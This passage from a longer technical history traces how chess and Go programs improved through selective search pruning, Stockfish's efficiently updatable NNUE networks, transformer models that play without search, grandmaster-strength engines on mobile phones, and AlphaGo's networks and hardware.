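| Stockfish, 2018 | Razoring (going straight to quiescence search in hopeless positions) | 2 |
| Stockfish, 2020 | Early futility pruning | about 50 |
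| Stockfish, 2020 | Several rules for dropping moves near the end of the search | about 200 |

Crafty lost more when both methods were removed than the sum of its losses when each was removed alone, so each method must partly make up for the absence of the other. A method's value also changes as the rest of the engine changes. Early futility pruning was worth about 30 points in Stockfish in 2018 and 50 in 2020. Only the margins in its code had changed, and VandeVondele attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search.

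### Why a slower machine can search deeper

If an engine examines N positions and has an effective branching factor of b, its search depth is roughly ln(N) / ln(b). The table uses this formula for three minutes of searching at Deep Blue's usually quoted speed and at 20,000 positions per second, roughly the speed of the phone program that won a tournament in 2009. The branching factors are illustrative.

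| Positions per second | Positions in 180 seconds | Effective branching factor | Depth in plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 36 billion | 6 | 13.6 |
| 20,000 | 3.6 million | 2 | 21.8 |
| 20,000 | 3.6 million | 3 | 13.7 |

With a branching factor of 2, the slower machine searches about eight plies deeper despite examining one ten-thousandth as many positions. With a branching factor of 3, it no longer searches deeper than the faster machine.

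Figures from real games suggest that a factor of 2 per ply was optimistic for the period. Deep Fritz's 18 plies in 28 seconds against Kramnik imply a factor of about 2.9. At that factor, 20,000 positions per second would reach 14 plies in three minutes. Deep Blue's average depth in 1997 implies a factor of about 7. Both estimates include positions examined in quiescence search and other extensions, so they overstate how much each extra ply multiplies the number of positions. Current engines are closer to 2. In Balla and Jahn's *Elo expected from LMR*, Balla notes that Stockfish passes 20 plies within a few million positions.

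A ply of selective search also adds less playing strength than a ply of full search, because the program examines many late moves much less thoroughly. Uri Blass pointed out in CRoberson's thread that programs that prune more play worse at the same nominal depth. Hyatt made a similar objection to CRoberson's calculation that reducing the branching factor from 4 to 2 makes a 20-ply search about a million times smaller.

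A millionfold increase in speed is about twenty doublings, which would be worth 2,000 rating points at the 100 points per doubling that Deep Blue's designers mentioned in 1995. Crafty lost only 120 points when Hyatt removed what he considered the two biggest search improvements of the previous 15 years. His experiment doesn't directly test CRoberson's figure, because Crafty kept its other pruning rules and very fast games don't allow 20-ply searches. But the gap is so large that the number of positions saved is clearly a poor measure of the strength gained.

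### Do these methods need fast hardware?

Some engine programmers argue that hardware deserves part of the credit for these methods. In the 2008 thread, Hyatt claimed that null-move pruning with a three-ply reduction would "fail miserably" on a 60 MHz Pentium because the remaining search would be too shallow to catch its errors. Don added that large transposition tables had to wait for cheap memory. Asked in *Hardware vs Software* whether hardware or software deserved the credit, michiguel answered "Neither!" and called the effect synergistic. In the same thread, Michael Sherwin guessed that most tactics take no more than about 12 plies, so with late-move reductions a slow computer would miss too many of them, while a fast one would still see them and gain from the extra depth.

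The best evidence for this view comes from tests that a programmer posted in Hyatt and Schroder's *value of LMR and null-move*, in which the engine Ippo played a copy of itself without null-move pruning and late-move reductions. The two methods added 130 rating points in games with 6 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and 242 points with forty times as much time. The second figure comes from only 500 games, and Hyatt objected that games between near-identical programs exaggerate differences. Hyatt and Schroder also discuss a match of 15-minute games in which Stockfish beat a copy without late-move reductions by 37 wins to 7, with 56 draws. That score implies a lead of about 108 points, compared with 60 in Hyatt's faster games against other engines, but the margin of error for 100 games is more than 40 points either way.

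Blass disagreed with the objection, arguing that both methods work at every time limit and so would also have worked on old computers in tournament games. Hyatt's own test supports him. Crafty examined about a million positions per second, so even a full second per move would have allowed it only a million positions. The two methods still gained 120 points. Hyatt's Pentium Pro of 1996 examined about 75,000 positions per second, or 13.5 million in a three-minute move. Even a machine a tenth as fast would have examined more positions per move than Crafty did in the test. Hyatt also reported in 2008 that null-move pruning helps less as searches get deeper, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method needs deep searches.

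The objection is stronger for older machines. Hyatt's first chess program examined about one position per second in 1970, which left nothing to prune. By 1980 its successor was examining about 1,000 per second on a Cray supercomputer. At that speed, a three-minute search with a branching factor of 6 reaches a depth of less than seven plies, and a three-ply reduction would remove almost half of that depth.

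Fast hardware also helped programmers find out which methods worked. Tord Romstad, an early advocate of late-move reductions, said in Wegner and colleagues' discussion that programmers had largely abandoned the technique for many years, and that most of those he persuaded to try it reported failure. A gain of 40 points is easy to miss in a few dozen games. By 2008 Hyatt could test a change on his clusters in about an hour, and he found that many ideas that had sounded good made Crafty weaker.

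## Neural networks that judge chess positions on an ordinary processor

Pruning reduces the number of positions an engine examines, but the engine still has to evaluate the ones that remain. For decades programmers wrote the evaluation rules by hand. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, whose neural network had learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, had beaten the engine Stockfish. AlphaZero needed Google's AI chips. By September 2020 Stockfish had a much smaller neural network that ran on an ordinary processor.

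### Large networks and slow processors

AlphaZero started training with only the rules of chess. In the 100-game match against Stockfish that Silver and colleagues reported, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. The conditions may have inflated the margin, since a fixed limit of one minute per move kept Stockfish from spending extra time on difficult positions. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

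AlphaZero played on four of Google's TPUs, and DeepMind had used 5,000 more to generate its training games. Leela Chess Zero, which Stockfish developer Gary Linscott helped start in January 2018, brought the same method to home computers, but only those with a good GPU.

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. It computes each new number by multiplying every number in the old list by a weight and adding up the results. A large network does many millions of these multiplications for a single position. A GPU can do them quickly, but it is most efficient when it receives many positions at once. Alpha-beta search can't easily supply positions in batches, because the score of one position often decides whether the engine needs to look at the next. Even with a small network, the delay in passing each job to a GPU would be too long at the speeds Stockfish needs, according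 to *Stockfish NNUE*, a wiki page about the engine's network.

### Nasu's design for shogi

The solution came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In early 2018 most of the best shogi programs gave a weight to every arrangement of three pieces that included a king, and added up the weights of the arrangements on the board. After a move, the program had to update only the part of the sum that involved the moved piece. This was fast, but a sum can't directly express how the usefulness of a well-placed piece depends on the situation.

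*高速に差分計算可能なニューラルネットワーク型将棋評価関数* (Nasu, 2018) proposed a network that could express this and was just as easy to update. Nasu named the design NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". It evaluates one position at a time on an ordinary processor, which suits alpha-beta search.

Nasu chose the size of his network so that the program would examine as many positions per second as it had with the old method. The network could do more arithmetic without slowing the program because the old method spent most of its time fetching weights from scattered places in memory, whereas a network can read them in long contiguous blocks. His paper contains no experiments, so the best evidence that the design works comes from its later use in chess. In 2019 Hisayori Noda, a shogi programmer known as Nodchip, built it into Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept.

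### The network in Stockfish 12

Each input to the network pairs a king's square with one other piece and its square. For example, the input "White king on e1, white knight on g1" is 1 if true and 0 if false. This pairing lets the network assign a different value to a pawn in front of a castled king than to the same pawn when the king is on the other side of the board.

There are 64 squares for the king, 10 kinds of other piece and 64 squares for each of them, or 40,960 combinations. The first Stockfish network had another 64 inputs left over from shogi, which made 41,024. It used the whole set twice, once with White's king and once with Black's. *Stockfish NNUE* gives the sizes of the layers:

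| Step | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, once for each king | 41,024 | 256 | 10,502,144 |
| Second layer | 512 | 32 | 16,384 |
| Third layer | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 |

The two halves of the first layer share weights and together produce 512 numbers. The program puts the numbers for the player about to move ahead of the opponent's, so that the later layers' output can depend on whose turn it is.

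Between layers, the program replaces negative numbers with 0 and caps large ones. This lets the network account for combinations of pieces. Suppose one of the 256 sums starts at −50, and a bishop and a queen on certain squares each add 40. With only one of these pieces in place, the sum is −10, which becomes 0 and has no effect on later layers, but with both it is 30, which is passed to the next layer.

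### Whole-number arithmetic

Neural networks usually calculate with fractions, but NNUE uses small whole numbers. Modern processors have vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The common AVX2 instructions handle 256 bits at a time, enough for 8 fractions of the usual 32 bits, 16 whole numbers of 16 bits or 32 of 8 bits. Each instruction can therefore do more arithmetic when the numbers are shorter.

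The first layer adds up 16-bit numbers. The program then limits each sum to between 0 and 127, so that it fits into 8 bits, and multiplies it by 8-bit weights in the second layer. It adds the products into 32-bit totals, which have room for large sums, then divides each total by 64 and limits the result to the same range. The third layer works the same way. The last layer produces one total, which the program divides by 16 to get its evaluation.

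### What one quiet move costs

Each input to the first layer has its own column of 256 weights. Because every input is either 0 or 1, the program can add up the columns whose inputs are 1 without multiplying anything. In the starting position there are 30 pieces besides the kings, so each half of the layer is the sum of 30 columns and a fixed set of starting values.

Suppose White moves a knight from g1 to f3. In the half that belongs to White's king, "king on e1, knight on g1" changes from 1 to 0 and "king on e1, knight on f3" changes from 0 to 1. All the other inputs stay the same, so the program can reuse the sums it already has:

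new sums = old sums − column for the knight on g1 + column for the knight on f3

The program makes the matching change in the half that belongs to Black's king. A capture requires one more subtraction in each half, for the captured piece. A king move takes more computation because every input in that king's half includes the king's square, so the program has to add up that half again from the beginning.

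| Work for both halves of the first layer | Columns | Additions and subtractions | AVX2 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up all 30 pieces again | 60 | 15,360 | 960 |
| Updating after the knight move | 4 | 1,024 | 64 |

The update takes a fifteenth of the work of recalculating the first layer, but the program still has to calculate the later layers afresh for every position. Their 17,440 multiplications take about 545 vector instructions. Counting only these instructions and the first-layer additions, the update reduces the total from about 1,505 to 609, or by 60%. It also reduces the amount of first-layer weights the program reads from memory, from 30 kilobytes to 2. The full set of these weights takes up about 21 megabytes, more than the fast memory inside many processors can hold.

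These computing demands explain how the network grew. Stockfish 14 had 45,056 inputs per side, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and its first layer produced 520 numbers per side. Eight of those bypassed the second layer. In August 2021 Tomasz Sobczyk doubled the remaining 512 to 1,024. He also cut the second layer's output from 16 numbers to 8 to limit the loss of speed, according to his notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021). The second layer therefore still needed 16,384 multiplications, as many as in Nasu's shogi network and Stockfish 12, although the first layer was now four times as wide as theirs.

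Sobczyk also saved space by mirroring the board whenever the king stood on the left half, so the network needed weights for only 32 king squares. In a later source file, Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, the first layer is 3,072 wide, followed by layers of 15 and 32. From version 16, Stockfish also skipped much of the computation for first-layer outputs that were zero, which made wider layers practical.

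### The gain in 2020

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the network against the hand-written evaluation:

| Time for each side | Processor threads | Games | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 60,000 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 40,000 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

The network roughly halved the engine's search speed, so its better evaluations had to more than make up for searching fewer positions. Both tests matched Stockfish against a nearly identical version of itself, which usually exaggerates a gain, and the developers warned that the size of the gain depended somewhat on the hardware.

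At first Stockfish used both kinds of evaluation. A patch in August 2020 used the network only for positions where the two sides had roughly equal material and left clearly unequal ones to the faster hand-written rules. This added about 20 more points to the engine's rating. The Stockfish team said when version 12 came out in September that it would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. In these tests, the engines play each opening twice with colours reversed, and the two games count as a pair.

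That autumn Stockfish, now with NNUE, met Leela Chess Zero in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. It won 18 games, lost 9 and drew 73. The result implies a lead of about 30 rating points, within the margin of error for 100 games. The two engines also ran on different hardware. *TCEC 19*, a report on that season, describes a machine with 88 processor cores for conventional engines and a separate GPU server. The match shows that a small network with a fast search could compete with a large network with a slow search, but not that it could do so on equal hardware.

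### Stockfish since then

Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation for almost three more years. The developers deleted it in July 2023, by which time it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, a forum post that quotes Stockfish's documentation. Version 16.1, released in 2024, was the first without it.

| Release | Year | Largest reported gain | Change to the evaluation |
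|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2023 | 50 points over version 15 | Less work on zeros, more weights |
| 16.1 | 2024 | 27 points over version 16 | Hand-written rules removed, second small network added |
| 17 | 2024 | 46 points over version 16 | |
| 17.1 | 2025 | 20 points over version 17 | |
| 18 | January 2026 | 46 points over version 17 | Inputs for threatened pieces |
| 19 | September 2026 | 44 points over version 18 | Inputs for pairs of pawns, second network removed |

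These are the best results the developers reported for each release, and they partly reflect improvements to the search. When Stockfish 17 came out, the developers said that users upgrading from version 14, released three years earlier, could analyse games at least six times as fast at about the same quality. The upgrade was free and didn't require a new computer.

Stockfish 16.1 added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, a division of labour much like the one in 2020. Version 19 dropped this network because it had been less accurate in some positions. It also removed some of the threat inputs added in version 18 because they were redundant, which made the program file smaller. Stockfish calls the new design SFNNv16, but its announcement doesn't give the layer sizes or the time limit used to measure the 44-point gain.

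Developers still have to weigh accuracy against speed. In August 2026 they accepted a slightly slower network because it evaluated positions better than the previous one. According to the notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), the better evaluation outweighed the loss of speed in games with very long time limits. An engine that already searches deeply loses less from a small drop in speed.

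### Where the knowledge came from

Stockfish's first networks learned from games that the engine played against itself. It stored positions from these games, each with the score that a search of moderate depth had given it. Training then adjusted the network's weights until it could estimate those scores without searching. An engine that uses such a network at the end of a ten-ply search gets a rough estimate of the score that another search from there would have given. Once the engine has improved, it can score new positions more accurately, and the developers can train the next network on those.

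Training these networks took far less computation than training AlphaZero. *Stockfish NNUE* notes that one person or a small group could produce a competitive network in a few days. This was possible because the network could learn from an existing strong engine, which AlphaZero did not have.

Later Stockfish networks learned from Leela Chess Zero, whose volunteers had spent years generating self-play games on GPUs. The game data include a large network's evaluation of each position after a search. By version 18, Stockfish's developers were training on more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, and for version 19 they used Leela's scores throughout. Stockfish users benefit from these evaluations without needing a GPU.

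The small network can't reproduce everything in the large one, but it doesn't need to, because Stockfish can correct many of its errors by searching further. Storing weights as small whole numbers also introduces errors. For version 19, the developers reduced these errors with quantization-aware training, which imitates the rounding during training so that the weights still work well once they are rounded.

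### Networks that play without search

A large enough network can also choose good moves without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) took 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position. The 15 billion scores took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor, or about a twentieth of a second each. They trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict these scores. To play, the program predicts a score for each legal move and picks the move with the highest score.

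The largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which the paper describes as grandmaster level. Lichess blitz ratings aren't equivalent to FIDE ratings because they come from fast games in a different pool of players, and fast games favour a program that needs no time to calculate. The network also depended on search during development, since Stockfish used search to produce every score the network learned from.

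*Stop Regressing* (2024) improved on the method by changing how the network learned from the same Stockfish data. Ruoss and colleagues had divided the range of possible scores into bins and trained the network to pick the right one. The new method spread each target over neighbouring bins, so that a near miss counted as partly right. On 10,000 chess puzzles, this closed the gap to a version of AlphaZero that searched 400 positions per move. AlphaZero searched far more in its match against Stockfish, where it examined 80,000 positions per second, or 4.8 million in each one-minute move.

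In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) tried to make a transformer as strong as possible instead of copying a search engine. They show positions in which their network, CF-240M, recognises a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break down. Engines often misjudge fortresses because they would have to search much further ahead to prove that no plan works.

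Leela Chess Zero now uses transformers too. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of them, BT4, which has 15 layers. Leela's developers say BT4 plays at grandmaster level when it picks the move it rates highest, without searching ahead. The paper includes too few games to confirm this. BT4 won all five against a human rated above 2100, about 400 points below the usual standard for a grandmaster. In competition, Leela combines its networks with a search.

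Playing without search doesn't save computation either. The positions that Ruoss and colleagues used have 28 legal moves on average. Their largest network would need about 7.6 billion multiplications to choose a move even if it used each weight only once per legal move, and a transformer uses most of its weights many times. Stockfish 12's network needs about 18,500 additions and multiplications for a position reached by a quiet move, so 7.6 billion operations would cover about 400,000 such positions. That count leaves out the engine's other work, such as generating moves, but in the amateur experiment with capped searches, Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat an engine at roughly the level of the best humans.

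## Chess engines on mobile phones

In 2001 the best handheld chess programs were only about as strong as a good club player. In August 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires ahead of three grandmasters. It ran on a processor much slower than a desktop computer's and used hand-written rules to evaluate positions, since Nasu did not publish NNUE, a neural-network evaluation method, until 2018.

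### The first pocket programs

The first popular handheld computers were Palm organisers, which people bought to store diaries and addresses. In *Little monsters!*, DuBois (2002) puts Pocket Chess, an early Palm chess program, at about 1750 rating points. Chess Genius, released in February 2000, was rated a little above 1800. Its engine descended from a program that had won a computer world championship in 1987.

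The chess software company ChessBase released Pocket Fritz in 2001 for faster handhelds running a version of Windows. Despite the name, its engine was a version of Stefan Meyer-Kahlen's Shredder. DuBois thought it safe to assume that the program's rating had passed 2200. It had also drawn with Peter Leko, a top-ten grandmaster rated 2730, at a side event in Mainz.

Pocket Fritz 2 followed in 2002. Mackey (2003), reviewing it for a computer magazine, guessed that its rating was about 2450. But Mackey was rated 1421 and could not come close to beating the program, and someone at that level has no good way to tell a 2250 player from a 2450 player.

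Better evidence came from the Mercosur Cup, an annual tournament in Buenos Aires that kept admitting a computer after most others had stopped. Chess Tiger won by two points in 2001, but a human finished just ahead of HIARCS 8 the next year (Alvarez, 2002, *Human triumphs over Hiarcs 8*). In 2005 Shredder 9 won, running on a desktop computer with a 3.5 GHz processor. *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that it lost a piece without compensation in round three.

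ChessBase then entered the handheld market. Pocket Fritz 3 came only fourth in the 2007 tournament, with 5½ points out of 10, according to pedrox (2008), in *Pocket Fritz 3*. The 2008 version of Pocket Fritz, which used Mark Uniacke's HIARCS 12 engine, won the tournament with 8 out of 10 and did not lose a game. In mephisto's forum thread *Pocket Fritz 4*, Harvey Williamson of the HIARCS team gave its performance rating as 2691, which implies that its opponents averaged about 2450. He also said that the result met the standard for a grandmaster norm, one of the results a player needs for the title. 2008 is therefore a reasonable date for when handhelds reached grandmaster strength.

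The choice of engine made a large difference on these devices. In *Pocket Fritz 3 in Argentina Tournament*, Cubeman discusses a game that Pocket Fritz 3 lost to Daniel Fernandez, rated 2447, who sacrificed a rook and forced checkmate. Cubeman gave the position to four other handheld programs. HIARCS 9.6 found the sacrifice in 8 seconds, Chess Genius in 24 seconds and Pocket Fritz 2 in 116 seconds, while a version of the free engine Toga took 8 minutes.

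### The 2009 Mercosur Cup

Pocket Fritz 4 used the newer HIARCS 13 engine and ran on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528 MHz processor. Stanislav Tsukrov, who wrote the program's interface, operated it. The eleven entrants all played each other between 4 and 14 August, and the program had a rest day in round five. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* gives the moves of all its games:

| Round | Opponent | Rating | Program's colour | Result | Moves |
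|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carlos Obregón | 2406 | White | Win | 33 |
| 2 | Diego Valerga | 2507 | Black | Draw | 38 |
| 3 | Ernesto Real de Azúa | 2453 | White | Win | 26 |
| 4 | Sergio Slipak | 2469 | Black | Win | 43 |
| 6 | Andrés Rodríguez Vila | 2522 | White | Win | 46 |
| 7 | Jorge Cori | 2424 | Black | Win | 67 |
| 8 | Silvio Oliveira | 2357 | White | Win | 38 |
| 9 | Leonardo Fusco | 2401 | Black | Win | 27 |
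| 10 | Francisco Trois | 2342 | White | Win | 41 |
| 11 | Deysi Cori | 2390 | Black | Win | 27 |

With 9½ points out of 10, the program finished three points ahead of the runners-up.

Some of the games were closer than the score suggests. The daily reports in Spanish from ChessBase (2009) describe how the program made a serious mistake on move 31 against 14-year-old Jorge Cori and had a lost position, but escaped when Cori made two errors while short of time. Oliveira and Slipak also had slightly better positions before the program outplayed them tactically. The reports identify a recurring weakness in games where the two sides castle on opposite wings. Such positions usually call for pawn sacrifices to open lines against the enemy king, but programs of the time tended to close the position instead.

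### Why there are two performance ratings

HIARCS and ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) give the program's performance rating as 2938, while The Week in Chess, a weekly news bulletin, gives 2898. A performance rating is the average rating of a player's opponents plus the lead that would predict the player's score. The two figures start from almost the same average but convert the score of 95% differently:

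| Source | Opponents' average | Lead for a 95% score | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIARCS | 2427 | 511, from the Elo formula | 2938 |
| The Week in Chess | 2428 | 470, from FIDE's table | 2898 |

The sources also disagree about the strength of the tournament, which organisers express as a category based on the players' average rating. The Week in Chess lists it as category 6, ChessBase as category 7 and HIARCS as category 8. The program had no official rating, so each source had to choose one for it. The average in The Week in Chess is consistent with a rating of 2000 for the program, and category 8 is consistent with 2600, the rating HIARCS lists.

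### What ten games can show

Either rating would have put the phone above Kasparov's peak of 2851, as HIARCS pointed out. But the phone's strongest opponent was more than 300 points below that peak, and at a score of 95% the rating depends heavily on single games. If Cori had converted his winning position, the program would have scored 8½ points and the Elo formula would give about 2730. If Valerga had lost instead of drawing, the formula would give no finite rating.

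A weaker program could also have scored this well by luck. A program with a true strength of 2700 that drew a quarter of its games against such opponents would score 9½ or more in about 13% of tournaments like this one.

The 2008 and 2009 HIARCS entries together scored 17½ points out of 20 against opponents who averaged about 2440. This corresponds to a rating of about 2780, close to the 2806 that Sonas estimated for Deep Blue in 1997. Combining the two results gives a steadier estimate than using 2009 alone, although the engine changed between the two years. The phone may have been as strong as a world champion in 2009, but twenty games against much weaker players are not enough to show it.

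### Speed and power compared with Deep Blue

The speed usually given for Pocket Fritz 4 is about 20,000 positions per second. Neither HIARCS nor ChessBase gives a speed in its account of the tournament, and the usual figure may be too low. At that speed, the phone's 528 MHz processor would have spent about 26,000 clock cycles on each position. The PC program that Hsu used for comparison in 1997 needed only about 500 to 1,300 cycles per position on its 180 MHz processor.

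HIARCS may have done more work on each position, and a phone's processor may have done less in each cycle, but together these differences would have to explain a 20- to 50-fold gap in speed. Even at ten times the quoted speed, the phone would have examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue. It could manage with so few because selective search skips most of the tree.

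Deep Blue's chess chips used about 480 watts in total, and the 30 computers that controlled them used more. The phone in the Mercosur Cup certainly used far less power, but reports on the event don't include a figure from which to calculate a ratio.

### Komodo 8 on a phone, 2014

Within a few years, mobile devices had several processor cores and ran many of the same engines as PCs. For a 2013 tournament between engines, *android tour* used a Nexus 7 tablet with four cores at 1.3 GHz. Together, the cores ran about ten times as many clock cycles per second as the phone in Buenos Aires. Most of the engines needed only recompiling for the tablet's processor. Critter, by Richard Vida, won at five seconds per move.

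In 2014 a software reviewer overheard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, claim that ten years of progress in chess engines had come entirely from faster hardware. The reviewer tested the claim by running the newer engine on the slower machine. Komodo 8, then the top engine on one of the main rating lists, ran on an LG Optimus G Pro, a 2013 phone. Its opponent, Deep Shredder 10 from 2006, ran on a high-end quad-core PC processor.

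The reviewer compared the phone and the PC by timing how long Komodo took on each to search the starting position to 20 plies. The phone took about 50 times as long. The reviewer had first considered Shredder 8, the best engine of 2004, but it could use only one of the PC's four cores.

Komodo and Shredder played six games from three starting positions, swapping colours after the first game in each position. Each engine had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. The match was short because the reviewer had to enter Shredder's moves into the phone by hand and tell Komodo when to reply. Komodo won 5–1, with four wins and two draws.

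That score corresponds to a lead of 280 rating points. Deep Shredder 10 had a rating of 2770 on a slower, single-core computer, so the reviewer assumed it would rate at least 2800 on the PC and put Komodo on the phone well above 3000. Six games is a small sample, however. If the engines had been equally strong, Komodo would still have had a one-in-sixteen chance of winning all four decisive games. The estimate of 3000 is also an engine rating rather than a human one.

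Adding 280 points to 2800 gives 3080, about 200 points above Carlsen's record. Even if this estimate is 200 points too high in human terms, Komodo on the phone would have been roughly level with Carlsen at his peak. Champion strength on a phone can therefore be dated to 2014 with some confidence, whereas in 2009 it was only a possibility.

### Stronger than any human

By 2020 a phone with a good engine was very probably stronger than any human, even under normal match conditions. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 needed only 7.2 seconds on an ordinary four-core processor to compete with a champion who had 120 minutes. If Stockfish slowed down on the 2013 phone as much as Komodo did, it would need 50 times as long, or six minutes, which is still only one-twentieth of the champion's time.

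The factor of 20 could be well off, because the calculation combines the developers' estimate with a speed test on one position. However, the conclusion would fail only if the figure were wrong by more than a factor of 20. The calculation is also for a phone that was already seven years old, running the last version of Stockfish without a neural network.

Stockfish's network also runs on phones, and Stockfish includes code for the vector instructions in their processors. Even at 20,000 positions per second, the speed usually quoted for the 2009 phone, Stockfish could examine 2.4 million positions in a two-minute move. That is 24 times the 100,000 positions that were enough for top human level in the amateur experiment with capped searches.

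Pohl's notebook runs Stockfish 19 at 500,000 positions per second on a single thread, so a phone would reach 20,000 even if it were 25 times slower. Heat might cut a phone's speed by half or more during a long game, but that is small compared with a factor of 24.

Players no longer need to install an engine. Lichess offers a browser version of Stockfish compiled to WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run programs at close to their normal speed. The browser downloads the engine and its neural network, and the visitor's processor runs the search. Browser versions can be slower than installed ones and may use a smaller network, but they too are far stronger than human players. In 2002, when the best handhelds played at a rating of about 2200, DuBois was already worried that players would secretly consult them during games.

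## AlphaGo: from a distributed cluster to one machine

When a chess program running on a phone won the Mercosur Cup in 2009, no program on any computer had beaten a professional Go player on the full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first to do so in October 2015, using 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. Two years later, a much stronger version ran on a single machine with four of Google's TPUs.

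### Why chess methods failed at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess.

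With perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search needs 3 million evaluations to look eight plies ahead in chess, but 15.7 million to look just five plies ahead in Go.

Evaluating positions was an even bigger problem. A chess program can begin by adding up the values of the pieces, with a queen usually worth about nine pawns and a knight about three. Go stones are all alike, and as The Economist's *Showdown* (2016) explains, a stone's value comes only from its location relative to the others, which changes with every move. Programmers never found simple rules for judging a position well enough to stop the search early. GnuGo, a free program built on these older methods, reached 5 kyu, five grades below the lowest expert rank.

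### Monte Carlo tree search

A Go position is hard to judge in the middle of a game but easy to score at the end. Monte Carlo programs therefore evaluate a position by running many playouts, which finish the game with fast, partly random moves, and averaging the results. Playouts alone produced only weak amateur play, because a move that one reply refutes can still have a good average if most other replies are bad.

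In 2006 Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, combined playouts with a search tree. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, records how often the program has tried each move and how those playouts ended, then runs more playouts through the moves with the best records. If the opponent has a strong reply to a move, that reply soon gets most of the playouts and lowers the move's average result. The tree therefore grows deepest along the most promising lines of play.

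By 2015 the best programs of this kind, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan, a high amateur rank. They were rated about 1,500 points above GnuGo, although Crazy Stone used 32 processors and GnuGo only one. But top professionals could give the best programs a three-stone handicap and still win, according to the University of Alberta's *AlphaGo*.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who is winning, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program ran many simulations, each with these steps:

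1. Starting from the current position, it follows the tree downwards. At each position it picks the move with the best sum of estimated value and a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. At the edge of the tree, it evaluates the position twice, once with the value network and once with a playout, and averages the two results.
3. It adds the average to the record of every move on the path it followed.
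4. Once about 40 playouts have gone through a move at the edge, it adds the next position to the tree, and the policy network assigns probabilities to the moves there.

The policy network took about 3 milliseconds per position, too slow for playouts that might last a hundred moves or more, so playouts used a simpler rule that picked a move in 2 microseconds. This rule predicted an expert's move 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the network.

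In the first step, the program chooses the move a with the highest value of:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations through that move, P(a) is its probability from the policy network, and N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. N is the total for all moves in the position. The constant c sets the size of the bonus and was 5 in AlphaGo. Suppose a position has three moves and the program has run 100 simulations:

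| Move | P(a) | N(a) | Q(a) | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.3 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The program tries B next, although A has the better average. If the value network gives the new position −0.2 and the playout ends in a loss, which counts as −1, the combined result is −0.6. B's average falls to 0.02 and its bonus to 0.58, for a sum of 0.60. C's sum has risen slightly to 0.62, so the program simulates C next. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has simulated most, in this case A. A high average is less reliable because it could come from a few lucky results.

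DeepMind trained the policy network on 28.4 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It then improved a copy through self-play until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. But the original worked better inside the search, presumably because humans consider a wider range of good moves. DeepMind trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, because training on many positions from the same game had led the network to memorise results instead of learning to judge positions.

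### What the networks and the hardware contributed

DeepMind measured the contribution of each part by removing it. All these versions had the same machine, with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, and five seconds per move:

| Parts in use | Rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2077 |
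| Policy network without search | 1517 |
| Playouts without either network | 1457 |

Removing the policy network weakened the program the most, by 813 points, even though a simpler rule replaced it. The policy network alone, with no lookahead, was slightly stronger than a tree search that used only playouts.

Extra hardware improved AlphaGo less and less. On one machine, going from one GPU to eight raised its rating from 2181 to 2890. The distributed version kept the search tree on one machine and sent playouts and network evaluations to others. It had about 25 times as many processors and 22 times as many GPUs as the eight-GPU machine, but gained only another 250 points, or about 180 for each tenfold increase in hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimated a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase across Go programs. Expanding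 the cluster to 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs added 28 points.

The AI researcher Miles Brundage told The Economist that AlphaGo's lead over other programs came at least partly from its more powerful hardware. The tests only partly support this, because with a single GPU and two seconds per move, AlphaGo was still rated about 250 points above Crazy Stone, which had five seconds.

### The hardware of each version

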